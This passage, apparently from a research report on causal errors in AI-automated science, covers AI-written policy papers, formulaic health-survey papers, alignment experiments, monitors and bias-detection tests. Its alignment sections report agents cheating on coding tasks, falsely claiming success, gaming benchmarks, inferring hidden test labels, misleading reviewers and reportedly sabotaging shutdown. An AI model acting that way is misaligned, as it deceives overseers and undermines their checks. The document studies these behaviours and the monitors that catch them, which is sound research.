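Analemma ran this evaluation of its own product, and two of its researchers were among the reviewers. The reviewers also chose which papers to read. However, nearly all the reviews are public, along with the papers, code and logs. Two auditors could reread the 64 reviews, check them against the files and sort the faults by causal structure. This would be far quicker than starting a new audit, and would replace the 22.7% with separate minimum rates for confounding and selection.

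### Policy papers and parallel trends

An agent can remove confounding from its own machine-learning experiments by giving every method the same conditions, but when it studies government policy, it has to use data from events it didn't control. The largest collection of AI-written policy papers comes from Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE), which David Yanagizawa-Drott launched at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab.

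According to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, the system uses Claude Code to propose ideas, download public data, write the analysis in R, and draft and revise the paper. Eleven models from seven companies rank ideas, review drafts and audit code, and no model evaluates its own work. The finished papers then enter a tournament. Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) says that an AI judge compares two papers without knowing which one an AI wrote, and that the project swaps their order to limit any preference for the first or second. The catalogue entry *Project APE* adds that the human-written papers come from two leading journals, the *American Economic Review* and *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. The TrueSkill rating system turns the wins and losses into a ranking.

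A tournament rating measures which papers an AI judge prefers. It can't be converted into an error rate, because a well-written paper with a confounded design may beat a dull one with a sound design. The same limit applies to research that uses the ratings. Zampa (2026), for example, uses the tournament to investigate whether agents do better on topics that economists have studied heavily. An advantage on those topics could come from better research designs or from more familiar prose.

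The choice of method is more informative about where causal errors could arise. In *AI One-Shot Papers*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) found that 64% of 592 APE papers described their method as difference-in-differences or the closely related event study, and another 20% used regression discontinuity. By comparison, about 35% of empirical microeconomics working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) mention difference-in-differences. Since a paper can mention a method without relying on it, the gap in actual use is probably wider.

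Human economists have also been using difference-in-differences more. In *Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields*, Goldsmith-Pinkham found that it accounts for most of the growth in experimental and quasi-experimental methods outside applied microeconomics. An automated system can easily run it as a routine, but Goldsmith-Pinkham warns that doing it well takes judgement.

Much of that judgement concerns one assumption. Suppose some cities start charging drivers to enter the centre, and an agent is studying whether this reduces childhood asthma. It compares hospital admissions per 10,000 children in those cities with the rate elsewhere.

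| | Before the charge | After the charge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with the charge | 50 | 44 | −6 |
| Other cities | 40 | 38 | −2 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is −6 − (−2) = −4, so the charge appears to prevent four admissions per 10,000 children. The agent estimates from the other cities that admissions would have fallen by two without the charge. This relies on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the charge, the average outcome in both groups would have changed by the same amount.

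The assumption allows the groups to differ. The cities with the charge already had ten more admissions per 10,000, perhaps because their housing is damper. If the damp adds the same number of admissions in both periods, its effect cancels when the agent subtracts "before" from "after". Difference-in-differences therefore removes confounding by anything whose effect stays constant, even if nobody measured it.

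A confounder whose effect changes over time doesn't drop out. Suppose the cities that introduced the charge had just elected councils that cared about air quality, and the same councils also replaced their diesel buses. The new buses alone would have reduced admissions from 50 to 44. The estimate then breaks down as follows:

estimate = effect of the charge + (change the charging cities would have had anyway − change in the other cities)

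−4 = 0 + (−6 − (−2))

The charge had no effect, and the whole estimate comes from the buses. The estimate is confounded because the election caused both the charge and the fall in admissions.

Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the policy began. This can reveal a gap that was already growing, but it would not detect the effect of the new buses, because they arrived with the charge. The check is also less reassuring if an agent tries many policies and writes up only those that pass, because some will have passed by chance. An agent that responds to a failed check by adding control variables can introduce a different error. For instance, adjusting for traffic after the charge would remove from the estimate any effect the charge had by changing traffic, which is one of the main ways it could help.

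An automated system can run the regression and check earlier trends for every policy it studies, but finding out what else a council did that year requires reading beyond the dataset. On the published political science questions, GPT-5.3 was much better at recognising when to use difference-in-differences than at getting the whole design right.

Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) describes how the economist Scott Cunningham investigated a different problem in a larger set of APE papers. He used Claude Code to extract all 651 papers then available and sent them to OpenAI for analysis. He asked whether the agents "p-hack", meaning they adjust an analysis until the result becomes statistically significant, and how they imitate the rhetoric of human economists.

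P-hacking, a form of selective reporting, often leaves an unusual number of results just past the threshold for significance. Confounding doesn't produce this pattern. If the new buses had a large effect and there were enough cities, the false estimate for the congestion charge would be far past the threshold on the first attempt. A collection of papers could therefore show no trace of p-hacking and still contain many confounded results, and neither the tournament nor a test for p-hacking would provide the missing rate. To find it, someone would have to examine the designs of a random sample of the papers and list what else changed at the same time as each policy.

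### Single-factor papers from health surveys

The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects interviews, physical examinations and blood tests from a sample of Americans, and anyone can download much of the data. It contains hundreds of variables, so a researcher can choose one possible cause and one disease, run a standard regression and write up the result from a template. *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers that did roughly this. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, and 190 appeared in 2024 by early October.

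They found several kinds of evidence of bias. For 28 papers that linked single factors to depression, they corrected for the number of associations tested, and only 13 of the associations remained significant. This correction addresses chance findings, not confounding. They also found papers that used only some of the available survey years or participants without a clear reason, which may be selective reporting if the researchers tried other subsets first.

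The design makes confounding and reverse causation likely. NHANES examines each participant at one point in time. If people with depression have lower levels of some vitamin, the low level might contribute to depression, but depression might also lead people to eat badly, and poverty might cause both. Adjusting for income helps account for poverty but doesn't address the effect of depression on diet. Suchak and colleagues didn't work out how many of the 341 papers reached a wrong conclusion for these reasons, so the collection doesn't provide a rate of confounding errors.

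The evidence that AI wrote these papers is even weaker. The increase followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and language models make a formulaic paper much quicker to write. But commercial "paper mills", which sell authorship of mass-produced articles, were already using templates, and people can download the same data and run the same regression themselves. The increase suggests that these papers became easier or more attractive to produce, but it doesn't show in which papers an AI system did the analysis, which ones it only helped to phrase and which it had nothing to do with. An auditor therefore can't treat a paper's faults as evidence about AI-automated research without first establishing how that paper was produced.

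### Four explanations for every signal

Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov searched about 30,000 signals, mostly combinations of figures from company accounts, for ones that predict stock returns. According to a summary in *Finance & Econometrics Applications*, 95 signals passed their tests, and language models wrote four papers on each, 380 in total. The four papers on a signal gave different theories of why it should predict returns, although the search had used no theory.

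This was a demonstration, not an audit, and Novy-Marx and Velikov didn't estimate how many of the 380 papers were wrong. The 95 signals had to pass demanding tests, so they aren't simply the luckiest 0.3% of the original list, and some may really predict returns. But prediction requires only an association, while the theories make causal claims, for example that investors underprice a company because they overlook a certain kind of spending. The tests that selected a signal can't establish which of four such explanations is true.

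The project also shows how a selection step can be hidden from readers. A reader who knows that a signal was one of 30,000 will demand stronger evidence than a reader who believes that a theory led the researcher to it. An auditor who received just one of the papers could rerun the code, confirm every number and find a reasonable argument connecting the theory to the result. The auditor would discover the problem only from the record of the search or the other three papers about the same signal.

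## The case of automated alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Developers rely on the results of this research when deciding whether a model is safe to release, so a causal error in it could do more harm than one in a paper about stock returns.

Laboratories have too few people for alignment research, so they want agents to do it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), from an Anthropic project, says there are far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. Handing the well-specified problems to agents would free people for the vaguer ones, and each of the project's agents cost about $22 an hour, including computing. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious plan, in which agents would help align their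 successor, the successor would help align the next model, and people would hand over more of the research each time.

### What an alignment experiment looks like

In a typical experiment, a researcher trains or prompts a model, measures some behaviour and concludes that the training or prompt changed it. In 2025, for example, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on computer code with security holes. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

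*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk et al., 2026) treats such experiments as causal inference, with the change to the training recipe as the exposure and the trained model's results as the outcome. The researcher can start from two identical copies of a model and choose which one gets the change. This rules out most of the confounding that affects medical records, where the severity of an illness can influence both who gets a treatment and how they fare.

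### Where causal errors still get in

The two runs may differ in more than the factor under study. If an agent compares a model fine-tuned on insecure code with the original model, the runs differ both in the content of the data and in whether any fine-tuning took place. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned a small model on harmless but unusual material. Of the model's coherent answers, 5.88% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% did after training on toilet humour and similar material. An agent without such a control would attribute all of the change to the insecure code.

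Unequal training time can mislead here too, as it did when an agent trained its new method for twice as many steps as the baseline. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and a twin of each for equally long on secure code. Only two of the 12 showed emergent misalignment in both of their runs. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, the insecure version had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 and still behaved no worse than its twin, but by step 40 it behaved much worse. The paper's title slightly overstates its case, because the secure twins trained for just as long and overtraining alone can't explain why the insecure versions behaved worse.

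An agent that lacks the resources to train models and uses existing records instead faces the full problem of confounding again. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026), a review of where causal methods could help developers, gives the example of a system that sends harder questions to a larger model. Comparing average scores can then make the larger model look worse, just as the treatment looked harmful when doctors gave it to the sickest patients. König and colleagues point to calendar time as another confounder. Better architectures might explain why newer models need less computing power to reach a given benchmark score, but developers have also increasingly chosen training data that resembles the benchmarks.

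Selection errors can come from how an agent chooses prompts. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of lying on each of 1,000 prompts. An agent runs each prompt once, keeps the roughly 300 on which the model lied, trains the model and runs those prompts again. Even if the training does nothing, the model will lie on only about 90 of them, so lying will appear to fall from 100% to 30%. Rerunning the same 300 prompts on the untrained model would reveal the mistake, because it would also lie on about 90. Dropping training runs that failed to converge can mislead in a similar way, as it did in the first example of an agent's selection error.

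Choosing questions after seeing the answers has affected the size of a well-known result, emergent misalignment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the headline figure came from eight questions that the original researchers picked because the answers were interesting. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on those questions, but only 6% of the time on the 48 chosen in advance. There was still an effect, since models trained on secure code showed no such misalignment, but the 20% figure is weak evidence of how the model would answer questions in general.

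The remaining error is adjusting for something that the training changed. Suppose an agent tests whether a training method makes a model more honest, using 500 scenarios that are obviously tests and 500 realistic ones. The training has no effect on lying, but in every obvious scenario the trained model remarks that it is being tested, which the original model never did. To get rid of "test-aware" behaviour, the agent drops every conversation that contains such a remark.

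| | Lies in obvious tests | Lies in realistic scenarios | All conversations | Conversations kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Trained model | 50 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |

The training now appears to raise lying by 20 points. The remark is a collider because both the training and the obviousness of the scenario lead to it, and obviousness also affects lying. The agent could have avoided the error by sorting the scenarios into obvious and realistic before training. Counting misaligned answers only among coherent ones, as Gupta and colleagues did, carries the same risk if the training affects which answers are coherent.

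### The argument that reviewers will miss the errors

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that automated alignment research could convince developers that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers can't release a powerful model to see whether it does serious harm, so they must rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and combine the results into an overall judgement. The argument has four main premises, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

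The best-supported premise is that much of this work is hard to supervise because it has no clear standard of success and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Gupta and colleagues examined DeceptionBench, a test of whether models deceive. Its designers reported 97.1% agreement with human judges, yet 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to decide whether an answer was deceptive. When Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers with different judging models and cut-offs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also describe an experiment in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, apparently to preserve themselves. Other researchers later traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

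People made those mistakes, and others found them fairly soon. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects itself this way, but they worry that alignment researchers may not get the chance, because developers could release a misaligned model before anyone finds the error.

Their next premise is that training agents to win human approval will leave mainly the errors that reviewers don't notice. They cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Agents in these tests sometimes put appearing to succeed ahead of doing the task, but the developers caught them.

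The premise also doesn't show that more flawed papers will get through. Suppose reviewers catch 80 of 100 flawed papers. If training eliminates exactly those 80, reviewers will miss every flawed paper that remains, but only 20 will remain, the same number that got through before. That number will grow only if the training pressure also produces new hidden errors or agents write many more papers. Bowkis and colleagues do expect more research, and with ten times as many papers, 200 flawed ones would get through.

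They also expect agents to make mistakes that no human would. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Wen and colleagues' agents worked out hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks the agents found, but they recognised them once they saw them. The causal errors documented in agents so far, such as choosing a run by its test score or adjusting for a later variable, are familiar from human research. There is little evidence yet of an unfamiliar kind of confounding.

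### Why a hundred studies may be worth five

The final premise is that agents with the same weights and training data will make the same errors, so a large body of their evidence is weaker than it looks. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each find a new model safe. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they may all be wrong.

Standard statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose *N* studies estimate the same effect, each with an error of variance s², and the errors of any two studies have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the average then has *N* terms for the studies themselves and N(N − 1) terms for the pairs:

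Var(mean) = (1/N²) × [N s² + N(N − 1) r s²] = s²[r + (1 − r)/N]

Adding studies shrinks the second part, (1 − r)/N, but does not change the first. Dividing s² by this variance gives the number of independent studies that would be equally informative, 1/[r + (1 − r)/N].

| Correlation between errors | 10 studies | 100 studies | 1,000 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
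| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the studies' errors have a correlation of 0.2, a hundred studies provide about as much information as five independent ones, and adding more studies cannot raise that above five. Suppose each study's error has a standard deviation of 10 points and the 100 studies show an average improvement of 3 points. The standard error is 1 point if the errors are independent, so the improvement looks real, but it is 4.6 points if the correlation is 0.2, and then the true improvement could easily be zero.

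Researchers can't detect the correlation between studies' errors from the results alone, because studies that share an error tend to agree, as the 98 agents did when their data file left out severity. Measuring the correlation requires problems with known answers, or a comparison with research that doesn't share the suspected assumption.

Nobody seems to have measured *r* for alignment studies, whether by agents or by people, so the 0.2 is only an illustration. Human researchers also share theories and methods, so the premise holds only if agents' errors are more correlated than theirs. Researchers have measured how often agents choose the same methods. Wen and colleagues found that parallel agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, unless each received a different starting direction. This makes shared errors more likely but doesn't prove that they occurred. Lowering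 the correlation is valuable because halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the ceiling from five independent studies to ten.

### Agents that reduced ten alignment failures

The most substantial evidence on the other side comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner, a different group from the CausalGame and ACED teams, had agents look for training methods that reduce ten known problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

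For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a method and trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes. A separate program then tested the model on three to five safety benchmarks. The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

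A method that raises a score from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so they couldn't succeed by improving one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| A held-out benchmark that the agents never saw | The top method beat the untrained model on all ten problems |
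| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | The improvement carried over |
| Conversations with Petri, an automated auditor that invents its own scenarios | Safer on almost every problem and length of conversation |
| Ideas from 28 experienced human researchers | The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people attempted |
| General knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions | The reported method for each problem passed the check, but instruction-following fell on all ten |

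The comparison with human researchers overstates how well the agents did. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not test or revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge biases it upwards. The check on general abilities was also loose. It could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, and instruction-following fell by 9.5 to 12 points on five of the problems.

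The baseline may also be affected by selection. For each problem, Chen and colleagues chose the model with the most room to improve. If they used the same scores to choose the model and to measure its progress, some of the gain would have appeared without any training, as with the prompts that drew a lie. This effect is probably small because the benchmarks average about 200 questions each.

In an early trial on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on that data scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

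### How the study reviewed its methods

Before training, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and couldn't change it after seeing the results. One AI reviewer read the code to check that the method didn't use benchmark data or copy a stronger model. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. Such mismatches were the most common integrity failure in *Into the Unknown*. Approval applied only to the exact code reviewed, and the testing program scored nothing else.

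After the runs, another monitor checked the agents' full traces for cheating. It flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%), and Chen and colleagues excluded them. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer, with some cases in more than one group. The attempts to mislead modestly support the premise about pressure to please reviewers. The 2.4% is a minimum because it includes only the cheating that the monitor detected.

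### What fixed benchmarks catch, and what they miss

Fixed benchmarks remove many of the choices that can introduce causal errors. The agents in the August study couldn't pick the outcome, drop inconvenient questions or adjust for a post-treatment variable, because the testing program ran the same comparison every time. Anyone who doubts a result can retrain the model and run the tests again.

The held-out tests also showed that some methods raised benchmark scores without improving the underlying behaviour. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), its best method closed 71% of the gap there. On two benchmarks the team hadn't seen, the same method closed 2% and −12%. In a larger run on ten problems at once, the highest-scoring submission reached 48 points, partly by refusing harmless requests. It exceeded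 a fixed limit on refusals and was rejected, and the best submission that passed scored 22.

The April study shows that a benchmark isn't enough by itself. Wen and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's unreliable labels. They scored each method from 0 (no better than the weak model) to 1 (as good as training on correct labels). The agents reached 0.97, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 in a week. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, and some trained many copies of a model with different random seeds and kept the one that scored best by chance. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and such shortcuts kept working on test data from a different source. The researchers had to inspect the agents' work to catch this. When they tried one of the best methods on a production model, it improved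 the score by half a point, which was within the noise.

A benchmark also can't show why a method works. The best method against deception closed 82% of the gap. The agent's paper attributed this to pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, which would force the model to attend to the truth. That may be right, but the method combined six kinds of training data, so the trained and untrained models differed in all six. Testing this explanation would require further runs without the pairs.

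Chen and colleagues are careful about such claims in their own analysis. More complex methods tended to score higher, but agents proposed them later in each run, when they had also learned more about what worked. Among methods from the same stage of a run, the correlation weakened or reversed. Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the agents' set-up to see which mattered, and found that scores fell by about six points without the shared forum. They treat this as only suggestive, because they ran each version once for this comparison, and repeated runs of one version differed by more than six points.

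The two papers disagree less than their titles imply. Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had good benchmarks, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of automating work that lacks them. People still had to decide which benchmarks represent deception or sycophancy, and Bowkis and colleagues consider that kind of judgement hard to supervise.

### No count of the three errors

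No study appears to have counted confounding, collider and selection errors in automated alignment research. Gupta and colleagues describe weaknesses in alignment papers but give no rate for them. Two projects from October 2026 instead test whether models can find flaws. *Tampered ML* (2026) uses flawed experiment designs, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that current research agents are not good enough at locating cheating in research.

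The closest figure to an error rate comes from the August study, where 26 methods (1.6% of the total) were flagged for resubmissions. Resubmitting a model until it gets a lucky score is a selection error, but only one of the flagged methods reached the top three for its problem, and none became a reported result.

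## Experiments on detecting and preventing the errors

The monitor in the August alignment study may have missed some of the cheating. Researchers can use a planted-error test to estimate how much a reviewer misses. They insert a flaw into some papers, leave others alone and see which ones the reviewer flags. If the reviewer flags 70 of 100 flawed papers and 20 of 100 sound ones, its sensitivity is 70% and its specificity is 80%. The test has to include sound papers because a reviewer that flagged every paper would have a sensitivity of 100% without being able to tell flawed papers from sound ones.

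### Choosing between a sound design and a tampered one

*Tampered ML* tests whether models can recognise a flawed experiment before anyone runs it. The team started with 981 papers that leading machine-learning conferences had singled out for presentation, and wrote short proposals describing experiments from them. Claude Opus 4.6 then introduced one flaw into a copy of each proposal, typically by changing about 20 words, or 2% of the text. This produced 1,858 pairs of original and flawed proposals.

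A model reads two proposals and picks the sounder one. It sees each pair in both orders and has to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Opus 4.6 scored about 43% even though it had written the flaws, so a model can evidently plant a flaw and then fail to recognise it. The team had removed pairs that some models found easy, which lowered the scores.

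In 20.5% of the pairs, or about 380, the flaw is a "confounded comparison", where something else changes along with the method under study. A separate category covers unfair comparisons, such as giving one method more tuning, and an auditor would call many of these confounding too. Stronger models beat weaker ones in every category. No category covers collider or selection errors, but at least one flawed design seems to contain a selection error, because it leaves certain failures out of a win rate. A model called this exclusion a red flag when the design came second, but praised it for isolating the effect of interest when the design came first.

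When a model got a pair right in only one order, the sound design usually came first in that order. An AI judge read the reasoning behind 8,781 of these half-right answers and found that 85.5% of the correct choices were based on exactly the planted flaw. The models could identify the flaw but didn't always give it enough weight. They excused some flaws as common practice, and they tended to choose designs that spelled out a procedure in detail, even when the detail was the flaw.

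*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar problem with AI peer reviewers, some of which raised integrity concerns about fabricated papers but still scored them high enough for acceptance. Audits that use an AI reviewer should have it check for specific errors and should treat any confirmed error as decisive, because in an overall score good presentation can outweigh an error the reviewer noticed.

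On 896 of the harder pairs, models did better when told that one design was flawed, and better still when told the type of flaw. But an auditor doesn't know in advance which papers are flawed. A reviewer told to look for confounding may report it even in sound papers, and this test can't measure that tendency because every pair contains a flawed design.

Auditors also rarely have a corrected copy of the paper to compare with. When models scored each proposal separately from 0 to 100, Opus 5 scored the sound proposal above the flawed one in 68.8% of 1,000 pairs, counting ties as half, while guessing would get 50%. Every model did 4 to 19 points worse this way than when it saw the two designs side by side. Even 68.8% overstates detection, because a model that gives the sound proposal 62 and the flawed one 60 counts as right, although any pass mark up to 60 would let both through.

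Some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements. People with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs, and the team estimates from their verdicts that 86% of the benchmark is valid (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%). The reviewers upheld only 52 of the 79 pairs (66%) that three strong models had all failed. For most of the rest, they agreed that the method had changed but not that the change clearly made it worse. Before learning which design was the original, they had picked it in 59% of the pairs. This shows how hard some of the judgements are, though it isn't a fair measure of human skill because the team had chosen many of these pairs for their difficulty.

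### What an auditor can learn from the trace

Luo and colleagues tested an AI auditor on projects by the two paper-writing systems they had studied. They added a fifth fault, changing or inventing data without disclosing it, to their original four. Half the projects contained the fault being tested for, which had either occurred naturally or been inserted by the researchers. In the version published in October 2026, the auditor was right 53.7% of the time with the paper alone and 81.5% when it also had the logs and code.

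Accuracy combines missed faults with false alarms. Luo and colleagues also give the F1 score, which depends on the two in a different way. When half the cases are flawed:

accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

F1 = 2 × sensitivity / (2 + sensitivity − specificity)

Solving these equations gives approximate values for both.

| | Accuracy | F1 | Sensitivity (implied) | Specificity (implied) |
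|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 53.7% | 0.42 | 34% | 74% |
| Paper, logs and code | 81.5% | 0.81 | 79% | 84% |

With the paper alone, the auditor missed two thirds of the faults and wrongly flagged a quarter of the clean projects. An earlier version of the test has separate figures for choosing runs by their test scores, the clearest selection error of the five. When the auditor had the full record, including every log, its sensitivity to this error rose from 32% to 67%, while its specificity barely changed, from 75% to 73%.

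The auditor worked from written rules for detecting each of the five faults, so the experiment tested whether it could find known problems. Luo and colleagues warn that their method may not generalise to faults they didn't plan for, and collider adjustment wasn't one of the five.

The trace doesn't help equally with every causal error. The table covers cases from earlier sections.

| Error | What the paper can reveal | What else the auditor needs |
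|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for something the exposure changed | The error itself, if the paper lists the controls and when someone measured them | The code, because the script may include a variable that the plan left out, as in the eye study |
| Leaving out a confounder that is in the dataset | The missing control | A description of the dataset, to see what was available |
| Leaving out a confounder that nobody recorded, such as the new diesel-free buses | A gap that a reader who knows the subject may notice | Sources outside the project, because the trace won't mention it |
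| Applying an eligibility rule after follow-up began | The rule and its timing, if the paper states both | The code that built the sample |
| Discarding runs or rows because of what happened to them | Perhaps totals that don't add up | The trace, including the abandoned runs |
| Reporting the best of many attempts | Usually nothing | A trace of every attempt |

An auditor who has only the papers will tend to find confounding and bad controls but miss selection errors. If the audit finds more confounding than selection errors, that may be because selection errors are harder to detect from papers, not because the agents make fewer of them.

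### Asking models to rate bias

Reviewers of medical and environmental research have tried using language models to fill in their bias forms. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* reports a test of GPT-5-mini on 128 observational studies of PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The model used the Navigation Guide, a form that, like ROBINS-I, rates each domain separately. People had already picked out the relevant passages for it. Its ratings matched the agreed human ratings 64.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% to 91.4% for human reviewers.

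GPT-5-mini's raw agreement of 64.5% was close to the 63% between separate human teams using ROBINS-I, but its kappa was only 0.199, about half the teams' 0.404. By the formula given earlier, a kappa of 0.199 means that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement. Chance agreement is this high when most ratings fall into one category, so a model can match many of them without judging the studies well. The comparison is rough because the two forms differ, but it shows why an audit shouldn't report raw agreement by itself.

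Models seem to do better when the form can be filled in with facts stated in the text. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* cites accuracy above 85% on a modified version of Cochrane's original form for randomised trials, and strong results on a checklist for cohort studies. On Cochrane's newer form, which requires more judgement, accuracy was as low as 57% in individual domains. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* reports that the model's overall ratings of randomised trials matched people's ratings more often than some human reviewers' ratings match each other, but less often than those of the most consistent reviewers do.

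None of these tests used ROBINS-I, and a model's performance in rating randomised trials is weak evidence of how well it would spot confounding. Still, the pattern suggests that a model could extract when each variable was measured and how many participants remained at each stage, while people judge whether any resulting bias is large enough to matter.

### When the summary adds the causal claim

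Models can also find causal language in large collections of papers. Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues used them to examine 194,631 cross-sectional social science articles, which measure everything at about the same time and generally can't support a causal claim alone. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*, 46% used causal language. The University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License* reports a share of 20% in 2000 and 60% in 2024. Like the earlier figures from medical journals, these percentages measure causal wording, not false conclusions.

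Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study that included an experiment with 1,105 people. Participants often took causally worded abstracts as causal evidence. They did this less with abstracts that carried a label describing the research method or that used the language of association.

Five language models then summarised 100 of the articles each. Their summaries could drop the original hedges and introduce causal claims where the article had described only an association. Asking the models to be cautious reduced the problem, and some prompts produced summaries that overstated causation less often than the abstracts did, according to the Annenberg School for Communication. Models can also generalise a result to people who were not studied. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*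 examined 4,300 summaries and found that they were twice as likely as the original abstracts to contain a generalised conclusion.

When one model in an automated audit summarises a paper and another judges the summary, the second may flag a causal claim that the paper never made. This is partly why the first field of the audit form is for the exact sentence and its location.

### A fixed procedure for the analysis

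Some developers restrict how the agent does the analysis, because careful wording doesn't repair a confounded estimate. In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026) describe oci-agent, which they built at Netflix. A person writes a plan naming the exposure, the outcome and the confounders. The agent then runs a template that uses established statistical software, and an AI "critic" reviews the results.

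For a treatment that units either receive or don't, the template predicts each unit's outcome with treatment (m₁) and without it (m₀). It also estimates e, the probability that a unit with those characteristics receives the treatment. For each unit, it then calculates:

m₁ − m₀ + T(Y − m₁)/e − (1 − T)(Y − m₀)/(1 − e)

Here Y is the actual outcome, and T is 1 for treated units and 0 for the rest. The first two terms are the predicted effect, and the others correct it using the prediction errors. The average of the whole expression over all units is the estimated effect.

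In the patient example from the first section, suppose the prediction model leaves out severity and gives every patient a 50% chance of recovery with treatment and 70% without. The predicted effect is −20 points, the same wrong answer as the crude comparison. But the model for e correctly estimates that severe cases had an 80% chance of treatment and mild cases 20%. With those values, each of the two corrections adds 15 points on average, so the estimate becomes +10, the right answer. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because it needs only one of the two models to be right. If the file doesn't include severity, both models are wrong and the estimate is −20 again.

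The template also checks whether the treated and untreated units are comparable. Units that were almost certain to get the treatment, or almost certain not to, have few similar units in the other group to compare them with. The agent then drops units whose estimated probability of treatment is outside a range such as 10% to 90%, and the critic has to warn that the result applies only to the units that remain.

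The template made a large difference in a Netflix study of whether a new type of entertainment keeps subscribers from leaving. Working from the plan without the template, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran an ordinary regression and produced a polished report. With the template, the same model's estimate was a quarter as large. Most members had almost no chance of trying the new product, and the early adopters may have been unusually keen customers. Nobody knows the true effect, and the smaller estimate describes a narrower group of members, so bias may not explain the whole difference.

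Chou and colleagues ran a firmer test on simulated data. They applied the template to 231 datasets from a 2016 competition and had the critic grade the results. The critic accepted 192 and rejected 39, and the accepted estimates were clearly closer to the truth. They also compared Sonnet 4.6 with and without the full procedure on ten of the datasets. With it, the model recovered the true effect in nine of the ten and was more accurate than under four looser arrangements. In one of these, the model wrote its own code and was explicitly told to use double machine learning, the family of methods behind the template.

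All the arrangements started from the same plan, so this comparison measures how well the agent adjusts for variables someone has already chosen, not whether it can choose them. If the plan listed a collider as a confounder, the template would still adjust for it. Chou and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of controls to people, because the choice depends on knowledge that may not be in the model's training data.

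### Job training and the $1,794 answer

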